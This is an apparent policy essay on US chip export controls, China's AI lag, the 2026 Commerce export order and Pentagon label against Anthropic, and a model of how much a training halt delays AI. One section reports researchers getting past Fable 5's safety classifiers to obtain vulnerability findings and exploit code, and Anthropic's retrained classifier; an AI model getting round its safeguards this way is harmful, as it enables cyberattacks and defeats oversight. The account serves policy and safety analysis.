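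Smuggling weakens the ban even while it is in force. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers inferred the total from press reports, online sellers and court cases. The Financial Times found at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips on sale in China in the three months after the H20 letter.

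TSMC made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips, believing it was working for other customers, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Huawei could keep assembling chips from that supply long after TSMC found out in 2024.

Building a domestic replacement takes longer than any of this, so a control has most effect after stocks run down and before local factories catch up. For Huawei's phones, that period ran from about early 2021 until August 2023. For AI chips it has not ended, partly because the Netherlands has never let ASML sell China its best machines, which print chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine, but it had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close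 to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### How much computing power China has

Nobody publishes a count of China's AI chips. In 2025 Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers for the research group Epoch AI and found that 75% of their computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. The catalogue covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese operators have become more secretive, so China's real share could be quite different. The catalogue also counted machines by location, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad.

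Other estimates are based on how many chips Huawei can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. That was roughly twice its 2025 output, which suggests about 300,000 for 2025. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had a reason to play down Huawei's progress. The gap between the two figures may also come from different ways of counting the silicon from TSMC.

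In December 2025, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who favours stricter controls, estimated that Huawei would supply 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output grows in these forecasts, but Nvidia's chips improve faster and Nvidia sells many more of them. The estimates depend on how many usable chips SMIC gets from its older machines, which outsiders can only guess.

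On these numbers, the H200 decision could have mattered more than Huawei's whole programme. Washington had approved ten buyers, and at 100,000 chips each they could have bought a million H200s. That is more than all the 910Cs Huawei planned for 2026, but most of the H200s never entered China.

Renting chips abroad may have been Chinese companies' largest source of computing power. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites critics who trace as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. It also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. The outlet is small and the critics have an interest in a high figure. But if the true figure is even half as high, Chinese companies had access to more than twice as much Nvidia computing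 power as Huawei could supply. The remote-access rule, which came four years after the first chip control, would then be the most important chip control since 2022.

### How many months behind

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from two months to nine. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese developers took to match each American score. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The data end at the close of 2025.

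The most detailed estimate for 2026 comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office. In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind. It used a statistical method from school exams that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if models were students and tasks were exam questions. On its scale, 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

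DeepSeek's own results put the same model only about two months behind. The results differ because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different tests. DeepSeek reported on public tests, whose questions may have leaked into training data. CAISI added tests that developers could not have seen, and it chose all its tests before looking at any results. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78% on a private test of translating software between programming languages, but both scored 96% on a set of contest mathematics problems. CAISI works for a government that wants the controls to succeed, but its figure is more reliable because choosing the tests in advance removes the easiest way to bias the outcome.

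Percentages make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart in 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg's analysts estimated a gap of 6% in June, down from 10 to 15% over the previous year. When both models can answer most questions in a test, they both score near the top, and the hard tasks that separate them have little effect on the result.

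In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. McGuire (2026), in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called it probably the best Chinese model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests that Moonshot published. British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking ability. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models.

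Later estimates are mixed. In September a Mozilla report put Chinese open models, which anyone can download, four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months, and blamed both export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. In December Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched an American model's level within 93 days on one index but trailed the best American models by 11 to 12 points on another, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

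The gap has therefore stayed between four and nine months on most careful measures, with no clear trend since the first chip controls. All these comparisons use models that the public can buy or download, so they would miss any lead American companies have in unreleased models.

### Did the controls slow China or speed it up?

People who think the controls slowed China can quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese labs also pay smugglers, rent computers in Malaysia and train on banned Nvidia chips, which they would be unlikely to do if Huawei's chips were as good. Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and the company cannot make enough of them. On this view, a seven-month gap remains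 even after Chinese developers have worked around the shortage with more efficient methods, and it would be smaller if they had all the chips they wanted.

That last step is hard to prove, because nobody can observe how China would have done without controls. American companies were ahead before October 2022 and have more money. Distillation may explain why the gap has not grown, since a lab that learns from a stronger model's answers needs less computing power. The gap could stay steady whether or not the controls work.

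Opponents of the controls argue that they gave China a chip industry it would have taken much longer to build. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told an interviewer in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Chinese companies once preferred Nvidia because its software was better and its supply reliable. The controls forced them to try Huawei's chips, which gave Huawei revenue and customers who found faults in the chips. Beijing's refusal to accept Nvidia's H200s fits this account. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather create demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

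But China was subsidising chipmakers long before 2019 and set up a large national chip fund in 2014, so the controls sped up an existing policy. The software that makes Nvidia's chips convenient is also hard to copy. Huawei counted 5,270 developers using its AI chip tools in a typical month, AsiaOne reported, while Nvidia counts registered developers in the millions.

Both sides are partly right, but about different controls. Banning sales of finished chips creates demand for Chinese ones, while banning sales of chipmaking machines limits how many chips Chinese factories can make. The machine controls work slowly, but the US and its allies have kept them in place and mostly tightened them since 2019, which has given them time to take effect. They probably explain why Huawei cannot fill its orders.

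The bans on finished chips have changed about once a year, and the short ones did the worst by the standards of both supporters and critics. The H20 letter denied China very little computing power, because Chinese companies had stocked up and could soon have bought more. It still cost Nvidia billions of dollars and gave Beijing another reason to tell companies to buy from Huawei. A ban kept in place for years at least reduces the number of chips China can get, which is what its supporters want, but when bans start and stop, Chinese buyers learn that American supply is unreliable and act on that even after the ban is lifted.

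## What short orders did to an AI company in 2026

Chip controls affect AI developers slowly, but in 2026 the Trump administration acted against an AI company directly, and customers felt the effects within hours. In June the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and the company negotiated an end to the order in 18 days. In March the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic's Claude models from military work, and the company was still fighting the exclusion in court nine months later.

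### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce. It could no longer let any foreign national use either model without a licence, including people in the United States and its own staff. Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access.

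On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's from the order, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The dispute was about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked. They rely partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

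Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the bypass had produced only routine defensive work. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. These models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration.

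If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive attackers of anything in the Amazon report. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a product to defend, but it named the models and reported the results, while the government never published its evidence. Officials still had reason to worry about what else a bypass might reach, since somebody had got past the safeguards within three days of the release and the underlying model was the same as Mythos 5. Anthropic accepts that no model is likely to fully resist bypass techniques. It said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a technique that unlocked a whole class of harmful behaviour in Fable 5.

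During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts thought highly of the old safeguards that had led it to send the letter.

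Anthropic also made promises that outlasted the order. It will give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, and provide computing power for government research. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. Under the proposed scale, a bypass would be rated by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. HSF Kramer noticed a smaller change, a new line in Anthropic's privacy policy that allows it to collect users' nationality. That could let the company obey a similar order without cutting off every user.

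The letter did not cause all of this. Anthropic had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, and for ten weeks on the approach the president adopted on 2 June. The classifier is the clearest result of the order, because the company built it in response to the Amazon report.

The order probably did little to slow AI development. It restricted who could use two finished models and did not mention training new ones. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the models for two weeks, which may have delayed some research. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could shut out people needed to fix the safeguards. In the earlier sum, the slowing of developers' work (*s*) was close to zero, and most of the order's value was in the changes that remained afterwards (*L*).

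### Is an answer from a model an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and export lawyers found its legal basis strange. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied on two provisions. The first, a section of the 2018 export control act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, a regulation, covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce used that regulation to restrict every foreign national, including Canadians, and did not explain which military intelligence use it feared.

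Commerce also had to control something that export law covers. Model weights are the best candidate, since the abandoned AI Diffusion rule had covered them, but the letter named the models themselves, which Mayer Brown calls a first. The act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Commerce did not say what that item was.

The harder question is whether Anthropic exported anything. When a person in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, but the model's weights stay where they are. The rules also treat "releasing" technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and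 2014, which are still on its website, it told companies that letting customers use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. On that view, Anthropic exported nothing when a foreign customer used its models.

Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a foreign lab copies some of what a model can do by asking it enough questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs do this. *Harvard Law Review* compares the argument with the rule on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can, with effort, work out source code from object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison may understate the problem, because distillation has been a practical way for Chinese developers to keep up. Even so, distillation would justify limits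 on accounts that send huge numbers of questions, but it is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian programmer.

Rozenshtein's theory that dangerous answers might themselves be controlled information avoids the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But it would support a control on particular answers, and the letter required a licence for the models as a whole.

Legion LegalTech, the customer with developers in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June over the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact". Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the export control act and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech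 sues US* (2026). Legion also relied on the exception for informational materials that had helped TikTok in 2020.

Legion would have had a difficult case, since the Xinjiang spinning mill in *Changji Esquel* had failed to overcome the export control act's exemption from APA review. Legion could have replied that the exemption covers only actions officials take under the act, and so doesn't protect an order about something that is not an export. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from its law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge considered the argument, so Commerce could still send another developer the same kind of letter.

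### How the Pentagon won one case and lost the other

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over a contract. The company let the military use Claude for many purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

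The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic under two laws, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

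Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the two social media directives and the section 3252 label. By then the directives had been in force for 27 days. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the dispute. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. The government appealed but, unlike in the tariff case, did not ask for an emergency stay. It may not have needed one, because the label under the 2018 act still kept Claude out of the Pentagon.

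On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to pause that second label, though its judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and promised a quick hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By August the government had stopped relying on that claim, because Anthropic cannot reach its models once the military has installed them. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael told Anthropic that the two sides were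 "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated the First Amendment, and that they should have heard from the company before acting. She refused to delay her order by even a week, because the government had obeyed the earlier injunction for five months without naming any harm.

At a July hearing, the government's lawyers had argued that AI models are so "staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026). Lin answered that this is true of every company's models.

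On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's holding that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has no remote switch, but this did not persuade the judges, because the Pentagon will want newer versions of Claude and Anthropic decides in training how each one behaves. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the judges also noted that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

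Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the act covers only deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Much of the split comes from differences in the wording of the two statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the courts also disagreed on points that don't depend on the statutes. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had caused the punishment, while the D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had caused it. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a hearing before the label took effect. The D.C. Circuit thought a hearing afterwards was enough, because the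 Pentagon had to move fast and had later considered and rejected Anthropic's objections.

Anthropic can use those conflicts on appeal. On 13 October it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

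In the meantime, the military cannot use Claude, and contractors cannot use it in their work for the Pentagon. The rest of the government may buy it, and contractors may use it for other customers, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The arrangement confused people. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was correct because of the 2018 act.

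| Measure against Anthropic | Began to bind | What ended it | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's and Hegseth's directives | 27 Feb 2026 | Court, 26 Mar 2026 | 27 |
| Label under section 3252 | 4 Mar 2026 | Court, 26 Mar 2026 | 22 |
| Label under the 2018 act | 4 Mar 2026 | Still in force | 276 |
| Export order on Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | Commerce, 30 June 2026 | 18 |

The figure for the 2018 act runs to 5 December 2026. Officials kept their label in force by using two statutes at once, much as Trump kept his tariffs in force by moving from one statute to the next. In June, Rozenshtein called the Pentagon's attempt "legally dubious", but half of it survived, so even expert forecasts of legal durability can be unreliable.

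The label did not make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. The company said the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but the injunction removed most of that threat within a month. The export order got promises from Anthropic in 18 days, perhaps because it took the company's best products away from all its customers at once, and perhaps because the government asked for things the company was already inclined to give.

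### Requests without an order

Officials can also ask companies to cooperate, as Executive Order 14409 formally did on 2 June when it set up the voluntary 30-day review. As of late June, the administration had still not published the procedures or defined which models the review would cover, according to HSF Kramer.

Within the month, OpenAI was reportedly asked to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Mayer Brown quotes a developer's 26 June announcement that fits the reports, though the firm does not name the company. The developer said it was releasing its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It called this a short-term step and expected wider release within weeks.

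An agreed delay is not legally binding, so it has no enforcement window. It also leaves a customer in Legion's position with no order to challenge. Companies agree partly because they know they could face an order instead. Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI limited its own release.

A request for more than a few weeks' delay has met more resistance. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. The companies said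 they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research at all because other countries may find the same weaknesses.

A company that staggers a release loses some weeks of sales, but one that pauses research could lose its lead. Companies also fear that a joint pause would break antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement approved by the president. LawAI's 2024 memo suggests using it for agreements to pause training or to limit how fast training runs grow. A voluntary pause on this basis would have a much better chance in court than a compulsory one, but every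 leading developer would have to agree to it.

### What an order to halt training would face

None of the 2026 measures stopped anyone from training a model. A president who wanted to order American developers to stop training runs above a certain amount of computing power would need a statute that authorizes the order, and each candidate statute falls short in a different way.

The Defense Production Act applies to domestic industry, so it reaches the right companies, but Mark and Scher thought it too risky to rely on because Congress wrote it to increase supplies. According to the LawAI memo, officials could try to "allocate" scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order the others to put different work first. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid pandemic, officials used the act to speed up production of masks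 and ventilators, not to prevent anything. Congress also has to keep renewing the act. The 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, though Hegseth still threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026. He wanted to force the company to supply more AI, which is closer to the act's purpose than a halt.

IEEPA would let a president act overnight. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling left intact the power to block transactions, but that power covers only transactions in which a foreign country or foreign person has an interest. The president could therefore block little if an American company trained a model on its own chips in Texas. Foreign investors or customers might provide the required foreign interest, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But a court would probably find that connection too weak to justify a nationwide halt. Stopping the country's most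 valuable industry from building its main product would also raise a major questions problem at least as serious as the one the tariffs raised.

Export law gives the government its strongest protection in court, but it is the least suited to halting AI training, since training a model at home is not an export. Commerce could still do a good deal of damage indirectly by requiring a licence before foreign employees could see model weights. Its legal position would be much stronger than it was in June, because the weights themselves would be the controlled item. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so such a rule might slow their work considerably without forbidding any training. The companies would then have to challenge a security decision without being able to use the APA.

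The success of free speech claims would depend on how officials behaved. Anthropic won its First Amendment argument in San Francisco largely because Trump and Hegseth had insulted the company in public and tied the punishment to its opinions. An order that applied to every developer above the same threshold, with test results to justify it, would give a judge little evidence of retaliation. Developers could argue instead that training a model is a form of speech, but Mark and Scher have doubts about protection for model weights, and Bernstein won only narrow relief, so this argument probably would not end a halt quickly on its own. Due process claims might be more effective, since Lin required a hearing in advance, and the D.C. Circuit excused the lack of one only because it accepted that the Pentagon had to act urgently.

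The cases allow a rough estimate of how long a halt under the Defense Production Act or IEEPA would last, assuming it took effect when signed. The chances in this table are judgements.

| How the halt ends | Closest cases | Window | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge blocks it and no court grants a stay | TikTok, WeChat, the directives against Anthropic | 1 to 6 weeks | 50% |
| The government withdraws it or makes a deal | The Anthropic export order, the 2025 letter on Nvidia's H20 | 3 weeks to 3 months | 25% |
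| Courts leave it in force during the appeals | The emergency tariffs, the label under the 2018 act | 9 months or more | 25% |

On these estimates, the median halt would last about five weeks. A quarter of the outcomes are much longer, which raises the average to about three and a half months if they last 330 days. The first row has the highest chance because the authority is weak and nobody can give a developer back its lost lead.

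Several things could make the window longer. After *CASA*, an injunction would cover only the developers that had sued, so the halt would continue for the others until they sued too. They would normally hurry, since a rival would already be training again. But a halt on every developer puts each at less of a disadvantage than an order against it alone, and a company privately worried about the technology might decide not to sue first. Judges would also defer more to the government after a real disaster than after a forecast of one. If an AI system had just caused serious damage, the chance in the last row might be closer to a half.

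An export rule on foreign researchers would follow a different timetable, because the administration would decide when to end it. Officials have kept Huawei on the Entity List for more than seven years, but they dropped the order on Fable 5 after 18 days. Rozenshtein noted at the time that they had a reason to settle quickly, since a long ban on a leading American model could shake confidence in the whole industry.

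## How much a delay is worth when AI improves quickly

The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a halt to AI training ordered on doubtful legal authority would probably last about five weeks. Whether a few weeks matter depends on how soon AI will reach a dangerous capability, how fast it improves on the way, and how much of the lost time developers make up. Under plausible assumptions, a five-week halt causes a lasting delay of less than three weeks, and perhaps only about a day. The halt can still be worthwhile if people use the time to patch software or improve safeguards.

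### A simple model

The model has four quantities:

- *W* is the enforcement window, in days.
- *T* is the number of days until AI would reach the feared capability if no order interrupted the work.
- *d* is the number of days in which AI capability doubles on a stated measure.
- *c* is catch-up, the share of the delay that developers later recover.

*W/T* is the share of the remaining time that the order covers. *W/d* is the number of doublings that would otherwise have happened during the order. *(1 − c)W* is the delay that remains after catch-up.

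All three assume that the order stops all the relevant work by every developer from the first day. Real orders do less, so the results are upper limits. *W/T* also treats every remaining day as equally useful, and *W/d* assumes steady growth.

The examples use two values of *T*, both counted from 5 December 2026. The short one, 390 days, runs to the end of 2027, and the long one, 2,000 days, runs to the middle of 2032. Both come from forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research itself. Many people fear this because AI might then improve faster than anyone could check it.

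### What the doubling time measures

The best-known estimates of *d* come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists as they complete more than a hundred tasks. It then has an AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to how long the task took people. The AI's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

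A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI can do, based on how long the task takes people. The AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knew the code would probably be quicker.

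In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days over the whole record, which starts in 2019. The estimate depends on the choice of tasks, and an older set gave 165 days for the period since 2023, about a quarter longer.

Progress has probably sped up since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For the assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this version have risen 1.9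 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

If time horizons have sped up as much as the index, the doubling time is now 131 ÷ 1.9, or about 69 days. That is the fastest plausible figure for the industry, because the 1.9 comes from one leading company. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, which gives a doubling time of 93 days.

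The table applies these values to four windows from the earlier cases: the export order on Fable 5 (18 days), the Trump and Hegseth directives against Anthropic (27 days), the licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip (96 days) and the emergency tariffs (385 days).

| Window | Share of time left, *T* = 390 | Share of time left, *T* = 2,000 | Doublings, *d* = 131 | Doublings, *d* = 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
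| 18 days | 5% | 1% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 27 days | 7% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 96 days | 25% | 5% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 385 days | 99% | 19% | 2.9 | 5.6 |

Even at the faster rate, 18 days would lengthen a ten-hour horizon only to about 12 hours, a change too small to detect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, which is more than any entry in the table except the 385-day window at the faster rate.

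Some doublings of an AI's time horizon are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, doublings are closer to equal in difficulty, so they are a reasonable unit for current models.

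A more serious limit is that METR's original tasks have clear answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks are longer and more open-ended. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

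Epoch AI similarly found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Another Epoch test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

The right value of *d* therefore depends on which AI capability is feared. Hacking is easy to check, because an attack either works or fails, so 69 days may be close to the right value for a leading developer. AI may be improving much more slowly at choosing which research to pursue, which takes judgement.

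### How much developers make up after a pause

During a pause in training, developers keep receiving the chips they ordered, and their researchers keep having ideas. The chips that pile up are called a *hardware overhang*. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a realistic pause would not cover hardware, so developers could scale up suddenly when it ended, and that the jump in capability might be more dangerous than steady progress.

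To estimate how much of a delay the overhang could cancel, suppose that a developer's stock of chips doubles every year, that its research speed is proportional to the stock, and that a pause stops the research but not the deliveries. A 96-day pause would then prevent about 105 days of work at today's speed, because the stock would have grown during the pause.

With the long *T*, the developer will have about 45 times as many chips by the end. At that speed it can do the lost work in about two days, so the capability arrives two days late. With the short *T*, it will have only about twice as many chips, and the capability arrives 48 days late. In general, the delay that remains is

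*365 × log₂(2^(T/365) + 2^(W/365) − 1) − T*

| Window | Delay that remains, *T* = 390 | Delay that remains, *T* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 9 days | Less than 1 day |
| 27 days | 13 days | Less than 1 day |
| 96 days | 48 days | 2 days |
| 385 days | 218 days | 13 days |

In this model, developers recover about half of a delay when *T* is short and about 97% when it is long, because longer timelines give them more time to catch up.

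Research may not speed up in proportion to chips. If doubling the chip stock raised research speed by only 41%, the 96-day pause would leave 67 days of delay with the short *T* and 15 with the long one. But catch-up could also be greater than in the table, because researchers could keep using existing models to design better methods while training is halted, and developers would then leave the pause with better methods as well as more chips. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

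The timing of a pause can matter more than its length. With the long *T*, a 96-day pause today delays the capability by two days. The same pause would delay it by about 80 days if it started 100 days before the capability was due, because developers would have little time left to catch up. But officials would have to recognise that moment, and much of the evidence is secret. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

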